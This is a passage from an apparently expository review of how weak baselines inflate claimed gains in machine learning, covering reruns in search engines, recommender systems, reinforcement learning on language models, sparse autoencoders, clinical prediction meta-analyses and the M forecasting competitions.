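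Wyder and colleagues hope to replace ad hoc comparisons with such tests, and *CTF4Nuclear* extends the approach to nuclear fission and fusion. But none of the original 12 scores measures speed, the subject of most of the audited claims. The two starting systems also don't meet the conditions that McGreivy and Hakim set for a good challenge, because standard methods already solve both easily. The organizers of a speed contest would have to fix the permitted error in advance, count the computation used for training, and persuade specialists in numerical methods to enter their own solvers.

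## Published comparisons rerun with well-tuned simple models

Researchers have also used stronger competitors to rerun published comparisons in other fields, including search engines, recommender systems, language model training and tools for looking inside language models. The simple competitor usually did much better than in the original papers, although these reruns have their own biases.

### Search engines

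In ad hoc retrieval, a program ranks the documents in a fixed collection by their relevance to a new query. TREC, an annual evaluation run by a US standards agency, supplies collections, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant. Researchers usually score a ranking by its average precision. At each relevant document, they calculate the share of documents so far that are relevant, then average these shares. If a query has two relevant documents and a program ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 1/2, so the average precision is 0.75.

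Because many papers use the same collections, researchers can compare scores published years apart. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues did this in *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009) to see whether a decade of claimed improvements had accumulated. A shorter paper on the survey, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, covers 108 papers from two major conferences between 1998 and 2008. A great many claimed significant gains, but the scores for ad hoc retrieval show no upward trend. Only three papers beat the best entry in the original TREC evaluation, whose participants had worked without hindsight. We would expect this pattern if each new method beat an old baseline and none built on the last.

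Terrier, a free search program that any author could have used as a baseline, scored 0.248 on one collection, higher than all but four of the results published since the program's release in 2005.

Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) argue in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that people have read too much into the survey. Some experiments use only the short title of each query, and others add a longer description, which usually makes retrieval easier. The best TREC entries typically used descriptions, so a paper that used only titles could improve on every earlier title-only result and still score below the best TREC entry. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared only title-only results, published methods had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection, and on two collections most of them had. The Terrier run also used descriptions, which gave it the same advantage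 over title-only results. Weak baselines were still common, but the field had made some progress.

Kharazmi and colleagues also tested whether a gain over a weak baseline predicts a gain over a strong one. They used 71 entries from TREC competitions as baselines and applied six techniques for making search results more varied. A statistically significant gain over a weak baseline was a poor predictor, and some techniques made strong baselines worse. Testing against several weak baselines hardly helped. One reason gains may not carry over is that a technique can improve a crude system by using information that a better system already uses, so it adds nothing to the better system.

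Neural networks then became popular in retrieval, and Lin (2018) complained that researchers were measuring them against "cherry-picked points of comparison". Lin tested this with Yang, Lu and colleagues in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (2019). They collected 109 papers that reported average precision on one TREC collection between 2005 and 2018, and compared the results with those of RM3, which runs a query, adds characteristic words from the top documents and searches again. In 60% of the papers, the best result was lower than RM3's with default settings. The highest score in any of the papers dated from 2009.

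Only 18 of the 109 papers used neural methods, so the counts help to separate overselling in general from bias against simple models. The best result fell below untuned RM3 in 12 of the 18 neural papers (67%) and 53 of the other 91 (58%). The baseline was worse than the median TREC entry in 44% of the neural papers and 31% of the others. With so few neural papers, these differences could easily be chance. Retrieval researchers were choosing weak baselines long before neural networks arrived, even when their new methods were fairly simple.

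Yang and colleagues then added five neural models to a well-tuned version of RM3, blending each model's scores with RM3's. Only one of the five, DRMM, made a significant difference. In the paper that introduced it, DRMM had raised average precision from 0.255 to 0.279. Added to the well-tuned RM3, it raised average precision from 0.299 to 0.313 in one setup and from 0.303 to 0.315 in another, about half the published gain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to the versions of these models in one software toolkit, and that they had judgments for only 249 queries to train on, which probably hurts neural models more than RM3.

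Lin soon recanted publicly in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), citing a year of exciting progress, much of it from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The earlier criticism of the baselines was still correct, but researchers' exaggeration of the first neural methods was weak evidence of how good the next ones would be.

### Recommender systems

Streaming services and online shops recommend items based on what each user has watched or bought. To test a recommender, researchers hide some of this history and check whether the hidden items appear near the top of the user's recommendations.

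Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found 18 papers in four conference series from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for recommending items to users. They could run only seven of the networks, even after writing to the authors and waiting 30 days. For each of the seven, they kept the original datasets, measures and test procedure and added simple baselines. One baseline recommends the most popular items to everybody. Others look for users with similar histories, or for items that attract the same users. Two more follow random walks from a user to an item, then to another user of that item, then to another item that the second user chose. An automated search tried 35 settings for each baseline, while the networks kept the settings reported as best in their original papers.

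One network, CMN, beat every competitor in its original paper, which did not report how those competitors were tuned. In the rerun on data from Pinterest, CMN placed the hidden item in its top five for 68.7% of users, compared with 70.2% for one of the random-walk methods. On Epinions, a review site, CMN did so for 42.0% of users, and the personalised baselines for 35% to 38%. Recommending the most popular items to everyone reached 54.3%, but the original paper had not included that baseline.

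*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) was a larger study that covered 26 papers, 12 of which could be run. It increased the search to 50 settings per baseline. Simple heuristics such as nearest neighbours beat eight of the 12 neural networks. After the researchers added linear models and matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers, only one network clearly beat the baselines, and only on one dataset.

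The criterion makes the networks look slightly worse than they are, because each network had to beat every baseline. Against four equally good baselines, a network would lose to at least one of them four times in five on any one measure, so about six of seven networks would lose. The studies are therefore good evidence that these networks had no clear advantage, but weaker evidence that they were worse. A single baseline that wins everywhere is stronger evidence that the networks were worse.

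In a later study by the same group, *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025) tested networks designed to infer why a person is using a service, such as whether a shopper is comparing products or just browsing. They ran the networks from five of the 13 papers that met their criteria, and at least one traditional method consistently beat each network. One of the random-walk methods outperformed a network called DGCF on every measure and dataset, even though they used better settings for DGCF than its inventors' code provided. They changed the settings because DGCF had fallen far short of its published scores with the original ones.

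The original papers show how weak baselines arise. The DGCF paper copied the settings of three competing models from an earlier paper by the same researchers, who had not tuned the length of the list of numbers that represents each user and item. The paper introducing KGIN, another network, fixed this length at 64 for every model "for a fair comparison". Shehzad and colleagues call this a mistake because the best length differs between models and can strongly affect their performance. Using the same length for every model can therefore handicap those it doesn't suit.

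Shehzad and colleagues also found that KGIN's music dataset had a leak between the training and test data, which affected 17,290 of 23,566 users. They removed the duplicates and made a new split, and several baselines beat KGIN on the corrected data.

Weak baselines can also spread from paper to paper. If the first neural recommender beats an untuned nearest-neighbour method, later researchers may compare their networks only with that one and conclude that the field is advancing. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that researchers rarely used the two random-walk methods as baselines, although both had appeared at respected venues.

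Rerunning a paper's code can reproduce a number exactly without showing that the researchers set up the baseline properly, as Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) point out in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*. They suspect that automated searches over settings are often incomplete and cannot replace experience with a method. The same concern applies to the reruns by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues. Thirty-five or 50 automated trials may be enough for a nearest-neighbour method with a few settings, but they mostly relied on the inventors to have tuned the networks well.

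The problem has persisted since the first neural recommenders. In *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026) tried to reproduce nine models from 2023 and 2024 that use a technique from image generators, and they call for a disruptive change in the field's research and publication culture. But not every newer comparison favours the older methods. In *Can LLMs Outshine Conventional Recommenders?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that recommenders built on large language models were more accurate than conventional ones, though much slower.

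### Reinforcement learning for language models

Papers about training a language model often use the same model before training as the baseline. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model answers many questions, a program rewards correct answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In 2025, several papers reported large gains even with poor rewards. The best known, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 maths questions by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards.

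Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven such papers that had attracted attention on the social network X. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score in the developer's own release or in a standardised evaluation. *Spurious Rewards* reported about 49% for its untrained model, but the same model scored 64% in the standardised evaluation and about 64% in reports from at least two other research groups. From the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21 points to about 6, and the gain from correct rewards from 29 to about 14. In some of the other papers, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in a better evaluation.

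A model's score can change this much without any training because it depends on how researchers run the test, including the wording of the prompt, the limit on the answer's length, the randomness of the output and the program that extracts the final answer. Here the simple alternative to reinforcement learning was a better prompt. If a model solves a problem but writes the result in an unexpected format, the extraction program may cause it to be marked wrong. Training on such a test could teach the model the format and raise its score without improving its mathematics.

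However, Chandak and colleagues compared numbers from different evaluations and did not retest the trained models, because they knew of no public copies. If a better evaluation had also added 15 points to the trained models' scores, the gains would have been just as large. This is unlikely if training mostly taught the format, but the published numbers are not enough to tell. Some of the developer's scores also came from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models did not always get. Chandak and colleagues admit that this is not entirely fair, but argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. Their analysis therefore shows that the papers had not established their gains, but it does not rule out that some of the gains were real.

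Later experiments help explain why random rewards can work. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave GRPO, a popular training algorithm, a choice between two actions that were equally good on average. Plain reinforcement learning behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted toward whichever action the model already preferred. If a model's favourite answer is usually right, this drift could raise its score even when the rewards carry no information. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the surprising results appear only when the model is already good at the task, while ordinary reinforcement learning with accurate rewards also works on harder tasks. *Spurious Rewards* had itself reported that its results often did not carry over to other families of models. The sophisticated method was sound here, and the doubtful claims concerned simplified versions of it.

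### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, called features. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept, such as legal language or the Golden Gate Bridge, which would let them detect the concept in text or amplify it to steer the model.

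There are much simpler ways to do both. One can steer a model by asking it in the prompt, and detect a concept by fitting a linear probe, usually a logistic regression on the activations, to labelled texts. An even simpler method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

In 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared these methods in a benchmark called AxBench, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. Prompting was best for steering, and difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The benchmark took its concepts from the descriptions attached to the autoencoders' own features. These descriptions are often inaccurate, and an autoencoder with a useful feature and a bad description would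 have done poorly.

AxBench was not a neutral comparison by the standards of Boulesteix and colleagues, because it also proposed a new steering method, which did well on both tasks. This casts little doubt on the result for prompting, since the researchers had no reason to favour prompting over their own method.

In 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether autoencoders add anything to a researcher's existing tools. They used 113 datasets for detecting concepts and made the task harder in four ways, such as giving the methods very few examples or mislabelling some of them. For each dataset, they used validation data to pick the best of several standard probes, then repeated the selection with probes built on autoencoder features included. The autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but including them did not consistently improve the results. This test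 avoids the problem with the recommender studies, in which one method had to beat the best of several others, because autoencoders only had to improve on the existing set of probes. The researchers also found simple ways to match other apparent advantages of autoencoders, such as exposing badly labelled data.

Some of these researchers worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained and released a large collection of sparse autoencoders. They had more reason to want the method to work than to fail, so their negative result is more credible than one from the method's opponents. The team published further negative results that year and gave this line of research lower priority.

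Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied that earlier tests had chosen the wrong features for steering. Some features respond when a concept appears in the input, while others make the model write about the concept when amplified, and the two are often different features. After they filtered out features that had little effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to methods trained on labelled examples. The autoencoders therefore lost in AxBench partly because of how researchers used them, much as a baseline can lose because it was poorly tuned.

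Peng and colleagues instead distinguished between detecting known concepts and discovering new ones. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can label examples and fit a probe, so an autoencoder adds little. An autoencoder needs no labels, however, and can suggest concepts that nobody had thought of, which a probe cannot do. This defence is reasonable, but it is narrower than the claim the benchmarks tested and needs its own baselines, such as a language model that reads the texts and lists what they have in common.

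### How critics choose their targets

Publication bias also affects papers that debunk celebrated networks. The recommender studies have "worrying", "troubling" and "concerning" in their titles or subtitles. A rerun in which the network kept its lead over a tuned baseline would confirm what most readers already believed, so it might not be written up. We do not know how many such reruns or failed new methods exist, because many may never have been published.

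Critics also tend to rerun papers that already look doubtful. Suppose 30 of every 100 published networks are no better than a tuned simple model, and critics are four times as likely to rerun one of those as one of the other 70. Then 63% of the networks they rerun will fail, about twice the true share, even if every rerun is fair. Chandak and colleagues chose papers for their popularity, and papers with surprising claims are probably both more popular and more often wrong.

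Choosing papers by a rule solves part of this problem. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched whole conference series to avoid hand-picking, and Shehzad and colleagues did something similar. But they still chose the field, and they had reason to suspect it because earlier studies had found simple recommenders beating neural ones. They could test only papers with working code, which were fewer than half of the relevant ones. This may have made the field look better than it was.

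Critics also have researcher degrees of freedom, because they choose which baselines to add, how long to tune them and whether to retune the network. Most of these reruns retuned the baselines but not the network, which is reasonable if the inventors tuned it well but not if the published settings were poor or incomplete. DGCF would have looked much worse if Shehzad and colleagues had used only the settings in its inventors' code.

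### A sample from many fields

Ellington and colleagues reduced these problems by choosing papers from many fields before they knew how any baseline would perform. They searched *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals for open-access articles from January 2024 to September 2026 in which a deep learning model predicts a number or a category. They kept the first set that covered eight scientific fields with at least three tasks each, 36 tasks in total. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, then attempted each task five separate times. Each time, it wrote one program without access to the test answers and ran it once.

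To compare tasks with different measures, Ellington and colleagues defined simple baseline strength as

(baseline's score − trivial score) / (published model's score − trivial score).

The trivial score comes from a predictor that learns nothing from the individual cases, such as one that always predicts the average. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than that predictor, and 1 means it matches the published model. In one task, predicting whether a protein will separate into droplets under given conditions, the trivial AUC is 0.5 and the published model's is 0.774. A baseline with an AUC of 0.74 would have a strength of 0.24/0.274, or about 0.88.

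Each task's result was the median of its scored attempts. Across the 36 tasks, the mean strength was 85.7%, well below the median of 95.5%. The baseline matched or beat the published model on 12 tasks.

The same strength can mean a large or a small gap between a baseline and the published model, depending on how bad the trivial predictor is, so the median alone doesn't show that the baselines were nearly as good as the published models. For one task on the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's typical error is 11.2 and the published network's is 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 95.5% there would have an error of 0.75, about three times the network's, which a chemist would probably regard as a large difference. In the protein task, a strength of 95.5% corresponds to an AUC of 0.762 instead of 0.774, a difference few people would notice.

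The mean is lower than the median because the baselines recovered less than half of the gap on six tasks. All six required the program to work from raw sequences, strings describing a structure, or atom positions, though baselines did well on several other tasks with such data. Each of the six also had at least one attempt that produced no score. Twenty-three of the 180 attempts crashed before producing predictions, nearly all because of ordinary programming errors, and the medians exclude them. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median at 95.5%. A researcher would fix such errors and try again, so excluding the crashed attempts is defensible for judging how good a simple baseline can be, but less so for judging how reliable the tool is.

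The model had access to the published score for at least 23 of the 36 tasks, but Ellington and colleagues searched its programs from the main experiment and found none that used it. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, the model received the data and the paper, with verbatim scores masked, but not the documentation. On three of the four tasks that were in both experiments, it did about as well as in the main one. On the fourth, predicting finger forces from recordings of nerve signals in muscle, its strength fell from 1.01 to 0.15. The missing documentation included a sentence of expert advice to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement, which probably made more difference on this task than the choice of model.

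The same experiment suggests that the model was not simply remembering the datasets from its own training. When it received the abstract and the test cases but no training data, the median strength was 0.17, and without the test cases it was 0.

Many of these baselines were boosted trees or small neural networks, which are simple only in a loose sense. They are better evidence that a standard model and half an hour of computing can replace an elaborate model than that linear regression can. Other rules worked against the baselines. Ellington and colleagues barred pretrained weights, which are parts of a network already trained on other data, because that data might have included the test cases. Many modern networks get much of their accuracy from pretraining, so a baseline may have lost because it had less data rather than because it was simpler. A longer search also seemed to help. On the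 nine tasks, the mean strength rose from 0.88 with one attempt to 0.96 with five hours of revisions, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the model had access to the published scores in the longer runs.

Ellington and colleagues did not rerun the networks, so the published scores they used may also be too high. One of these scores, 0.887, was the best of 488 versions of the model. Its inventors had reported 0.883 for their main version.

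The table compares these results with those of the other reruns.

| Published models | How researchers chose them | Models tested | Matched or beaten by a simpler or standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers for fluid equations | Mostly highly cited papers | 10 | 7 |
| Neural recommenders, 2015–2018 | All relevant papers at six conference series with working code | 12 | 11 |
| Intent-aware recommenders | Relevant papers in leading venues with working code | 5 | 5 |
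| Deep learning in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals | First set covering eight fields, with public data | 36 | 12 |

The broad sample has by far the lowest share of defeats. Some of the difference probably comes from how critics chose which papers to rerun, but the table does not show how much. The recommender studies required a network to beat the best of several baselines, while Ellington and colleagues took the median of five attempts. Leading scientific journals may also select stronger papers than computer science conferences do, and deep learning may suit protein sequences better than tables of purchases.

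Ellington and colleagues also had a stake in the result, because they propose automated baselines as a check for authors and reviewers, and strong baselines make that proposal more attractive. Even so, the published model stayed ahead on 24 of the 36 tasks. On about six of those, the baseline recovered more than 95% of the gap, so another run might reverse the order. On six others it recovered less than half. A sample of this size is compatible with anywhere from a fifth to a half of elaborate models in prestigious journals doing no better than a program that a language model can write in one attempt.

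## Meta-analyses and blind competitions comparing simple and complex models

The results of reruns depend on which papers critics pick and how well they set up other people's methods. Meta-analyses and blind competitions avoid some of these problems. In a meta-analysis, researchers pool all the studies they can find on a question, whichever method won. In a blind competition, inventors run their own methods, and organisers score the predictions against answers the inventors have not seen.

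### What pooling can remove

As in the earlier calculation, averaging many studies shrinks the noise but leaves b, the handicap of a neglected baseline, unchanged. Reviewers can estimate b if they grade the fairness of every comparison separately from its result. The complex models' average lead in the fair comparisons then estimates their true lead δ, and their average lead in the unfair ones estimates δ + b, so the difference estimates b. This is valid only if δ is about the same in both groups. If the fair comparisons happen to come from problems where complex models have little to offer, this method overestimates b by counting a difference between the problems as bias.

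Reviewers can also look for selective publication by checking whether published leads shrink as studies get larger, which should happen if the leads are due to luck but not if they come from a weak baseline.

### Logistic regression against machine learning in medicine

The best-known pooled comparison of simple and complex models comes from medicine. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered papers from January 2016 to August 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome for individual patients. The review excluded papers that introduced a new modelling approach, so the 71 included studies were mostly by researchers with no algorithm of their own to promote. The most common machine learning methods were single decision trees, random forests, neural networks and support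 vector machines. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights counted as logistic regression.

They looked for five signs that a comparison was unfair:

- The researchers tested a model's performance in a biased or unclear way.
- They used the data to select variables before fitting one kind of model but not the other.
- They treated continuous variables, such as age, differently for the two.
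- They gave the two models different variables.
- They corrected for a rare outcome in only one of them.

A comparison was at low risk of bias only if it clearly showed none of these signs. Christodoulou and colleagues pooled 282 comparisons from 58 of the papers on the logit scale, where each AUC becomes ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). This stretches the scale near 1, where gains are harder to make. The last column of the table converts their results into the AUC that machine learning would reach where logistic regression has 0.75.

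| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Lead of machine learning, logit scale (95% interval) | Equivalent AUC, against 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |

Without the split, machine learning led by 0.25, and a reader would have concluded that it usually helps.

The contrast is relevant to whether overselling hurts simple models in particular. Four of the five signs concern unequal treatment, which could have favoured either side, but machine learning came out ahead in the biased comparisons. Part of the reason is probably that biased or unclear testing was the most common problem. Testing a model on patients also used to build it inflates the measured performance of a flexible model far more than that of a regression, as happened with the neural network in the readmission study by Wang and colleagues.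 Simple models can therefore lose unfairly even when researchers have no new method to promote.

### What the contrast leaves confounded

Studies weren't randomly assigned to be careful or careless, so something other than bias could explain why machine learning has a smaller lead in the careful ones. Teams that test their models properly may work on different diseases, have fewer variables or know more about regression. Christodoulou and colleagues also counted a comparison as high-risk if the paper was unclear, so some of those 137 comparisons may have been fair.

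A comparison rated "low risk" may still have used poorly tuned models, because none of the five signs concerns tuning. For the most common algorithms, at least half of the studies did not make clear how the researchers had chosen the settings. Poor tuning usually hurts a flexible model more, so some of the ties may understate how well machine learning can perform. But regression also had room to improve. Only seven of the 71 studies examined whether a variable's effect was curved, and 63 did not mention combinations of variables.

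Single trees did worse than the other machine learning methods throughout, so averaging all the algorithms together understates how well a good one can perform. Most of the neural networks had only one hidden layer.

The datasets were also small, with a median of 1,250 patients, 19 variables and eight events per variable. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many events per variable as logistic regression to perform stably. It also criticises the 2019 review for not investigating whether sample size, the number of variables or tuning explained the differences in performance. Christodoulou and colleagues had listed this as a limitation, and thought it better to study these factors by varying them on the same datasets.

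The review had 23 comparisons with more than 100 variables, all at high risk of bias, and the median difference in AUC was −0.005, slightly in favour of regression. This is weak evidence against some people's expectation that machine learning does best when there are very many variables, because the comparisons came from only seven studies.

The interval for the fair comparisons is also wide. Where regression has an AUC of 0.75, machine learning could be anywhere from 0.04 worse to 0.03 better, and a gain of 0.03 could matter in a hospital. The review's title is accurate if it means that the fair comparisons showed no benefit, but those comparisons did not show that the two kinds of model are equally good.

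### A neutral benchmark on 243 datasets

A benchmark can avoid most of this confounding by running the same two methods in the same way on many datasets. It needs many because the difference in the methods' performance varies from one dataset to the next. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points in error rate takes about 43 datasets if that difference has a standard deviation of 7 points across datasets. Most of the comparisons of classifiers for gene activity data that the paper reviews used 2 to 11 datasets.

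Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018), in *Random forest versus logistic regression*, compared the two methods on 243 datasets. They started with about 20,000 datasets on OpenML, a public platform, and kept those with a yes-or-no outcome, no missing values and no more variables than cases. They removed duplicates, obviously simulated data and datasets on which either method failed. Boulesteix had proposed the criteria for neutral comparisons described at the beginning, and all three researchers considered themselves equally familiar with both methods. They ran random forests on default settings and logistic regression without a penalty because, in their experience, people in applied fields tend to use methods in their simplest form.

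The random forest was more accurate on 69% of the datasets and had the higher AUC on 72%. Where logistic regression did better, its lead was small. The random forest's mean AUC was 0.867, compared with 0.826 for logistic regression, a difference of 0.041 (95% interval 0.031 to 0.053).

The more sophisticated model clearly did better in this neutral comparison. Its lead is about 0.32 when the two averages are converted to the logit scale, which is almost as large as in the high-risk clinical comparisons and well outside the interval for the fair ones.

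### How both can be right

The number of cases per variable may be part of the explanation. In the benchmark, the forest's advantage in accuracy was negligible with more than 100 cases per variable and large with ten or fewer. A regression without a penalty overfits when there are few cases per variable. The median clinical study had 1,250 patients and 19 variables, or roughly 66 patients per variable, which is much closer to the range where the two methods tied. Some clinical studies also used a penalized regression.

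The random forest did comparatively badly on datasets with fewer than five variables, probably because there were few combinations of variables for it to use.

Couronné and colleagues also tested one strong algorithm, whereas the clinical review pooled strong and weak ones. Clinical researchers may have prepared the data for regression by hand, for example by choosing the variables, while the benchmark used the variables unchanged. *Don't dismiss logistic regression* (2020) found a larger lead for random forests, 0.061 in AUC on 556 OpenML datasets, and investigated whether it arose because the regression lacked terms for combinations of variables. If so, a skilled analyst could close some of the gap with a simple model by adding those terms, but a user who runs the default regression could not.

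Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that machine learning works best where the signal is strong, as in handwriting recognition, and that clinical problems often have a weak one. But the forest's lead was only slightly smaller on the 67 of the 243 datasets that came from biology and medicine, so knowing that data are medical is not enough to tell whether a complex model will help. These datasets may still differ from hospital records, since someone chose to share them on a platform for testing algorithms.

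A tie can also mean that both models have extracted nearly all the predictive information in the recorded variables. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) used 99,343 American hospital stays of patients with diabetes to estimate that no model using those records could predict readmission with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on patients who returned and on patients who did not) above about 0.6225. Their tuned boosted trees reached 0.6223. This would explain why readmission researchers so often find that a more elaborate model gains little.

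The estimate can't rule out a better model. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the limit from the probabilities that flexible models predicted, and when a model's probabilities are accurate on average, the formula gives roughly that model's own balanced accuracy. A gap close to zero therefore shows mostly that the probabilities were well calibrated. The researchers describe the estimate as a lower bound because it was still rising slightly as they added data.

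### Pooled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer meta-analyses mostly favour machine learning, but few of them separate studies by risk of bias, which is what made the 2019 review informative. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies that predicted whether fertility treatment would lead to a birth. Where researchers had fitted both machine learning and logistic regression to the same data, the best machine learning model had an AUC 0.056 higher than logistic regression (95% interval 0.017 to 0.090).

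That figure compares the best of several machine learning models with one regression, so the winner's curse accounts for part of it. Shahzad and colleagues rated 47 of the 48 studies as being at high or unclear risk of bias, which left almost no comparisons at low risk of bias to check the others against. The average AUC was 0.814 for models tested only on data from the same source as their training data and 0.756 for models tested on later patients or at another centre, though the difference was not statistically significant. The highest average, 0.910, came from models whose developers had not stated when in the treatment doctors should use them. Such models can include information from late in the treatment, and a prediction that needs a pregnancy test result comes too late to help choose a treatment.

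Other reviewers compared machine learning with older clinical scores. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, pooled 12 studies of narrowed coronary arteries, with 89,143 patients, and found that machine learning led by 0.09. *Comparing the Performance of Machine Learning Models and Conventional Risk Scores* (2025) reports the same lead in predicting deaths after a procedure to open blocked arteries, 0.88 against 0.79, but from only four studies.

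Neither figure isolates the effect of complexity. Some of the scores are decades old, and a new model has the advantage of being fitted to similar patients, often with more information about each. In two of the 12 studies of coronary arteries, the machine learning model was itself a logistic regression. Guo and colleagues also took the best model from each study that had several. When they averaged each algorithm over all the studies that used it, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.78, deep learning 0.79 and one popular version of boosted trees 0.82.

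Reviewers often have to pool different studies for each kind of model. Four recent examples are *Clinical prediction rules for cognitive outcomes post-stroke* (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak* (2026), *Risk prediction models for inadequate bowel preparation before colonoscopy* (2026) and *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (2025). The table gives the average AUCs from these reviews in the same order.

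| Outcome to predict | Machine learning | Regression or mostly regression |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment after a stroke | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Leak at the surgical join after stomach cancer surgery | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Poor bowel preparation before colonoscopy | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| No benefit from removing a clot after a stroke | 0.81 | 0.83 |

These differences are hard to interpret because the patients, the variables and the tests varied along with the models. The figures for surgical leaks come from only two machine learning studies and four regression studies. In the last row, the regression models ranged from 0.78 to 0.87 and the machine learning models from 0.65 to 0.98, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular model will perform.

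Poor reporting limits which studies a meta-analysis can include. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* (2025) covers 196 studies but could use only 39 in its main comparison with traditional methods. Fourteen otherwise suitable studies presented their results only as graphs, without the numbers.

Individual studies are often too small to find a difference in either direction. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.881 for logistic regression, 0.885 for boosted trees and 0.870 for a random forest in 78 patients. The smallest gap the study could reliably detect was about 0.031, twice the gap between the best and worst models. Unusually, the paper warns that such a tie is not evidence that the models are equally good. Many similar ties probably appear in the literature as support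 for simple models.

### A review of forecasting by advocates of simplicity

The argument for simple methods is older in forecasting, and researchers there make it more confidently. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favour complex methods in any of the papers, and in the 25 papers that allowed a calculation, complexity increased forecast error by 27% on average.

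Armstrong had argued for simple forecasting methods since at least the 1980s, so the review does not meet the criterion of neutral authorship. Some of its 32 papers also came from the special issue on simplicity that it introduced. A set of papers in which complex methods never win is about as suspicious as the 43 method papers in which new methods never lost. Publication bias can also favour surprising wins by simple methods.

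The results also depend on how "simple" is defined. Green and Armstrong call forecasting simple if, among other things, decision-makers can easily understand the method and the relationships in the model. By this standard, an average of several models may count as simple because a manager can understand an average, even if each model took some effort to fit. Such averages are often hard to beat, so classifying them as simple or complex could change the result considerably.

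Other forecasters objected to general rules of this kind. In a companion paper in the same issue, Armstrong, Green and Graefe urged forecasters to be conservative. Fildes and Petropoulos replied that no single extrapolation method suits every problem and that forecasters should look at the data before applying simple rules.

The review's average may still be a fair description of what happens when people choose complicated methods without much skill, but forecasting competitions provide better evidence about the best complicated methods.

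### The M competitions

Spyros Makridakis has organised the M competitions in forecasting since 1982. Entrants receive the early part of many time series, such as monthly sales or economic figures, and submit forecasts for the rest. The organisers score every valid entry by comparing its forecasts with what happened. Entrants cannot drop the datasets on which their method did badly or pick a convenient measure afterwards.

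In the first and third competitions, complex methods were not generally more accurate than simple ones. The results were different in the fourth (M4, 2018) and fifth (M5, 2020). The organisers of both included benchmarks based on exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones. The M4 benchmark averaged the forecasts from three versions of this method. The strongest M5 benchmark forecast each product's sales in each shop and added up the results. The table draws on the organisers' own reports.

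| | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|
| Series to forecast | 100,000, from many fields | 42,840, on sales at Walmart |
| Entries | 49 | 5,507 teams |
| Entries at least as good as the benchmark | 17 (35%) | 415 (7.5%) |
| Error of the best entry relative to the benchmark | about 9% lower | about 22% lower |

Both sides of the argument can cite these results. Most entries were less accurate than the benchmark, and about half the M5 teams did worse than even a naive forecast that repeats the last value. But the best entries used sophisticated methods and beat the benchmarks by a wide margin. Slawek Smyl won M4 with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and a university student won M5 with an average of several boosted tree models.

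The high failure rates mostly show that complicated methods are easy to misuse, not that they usually fail. Many M4 entries were statistical methods or combinations of them. Entrants varied enormously in skill and effort, and M5 ran on Kaggle, a public platform where many people enter competitions casually.

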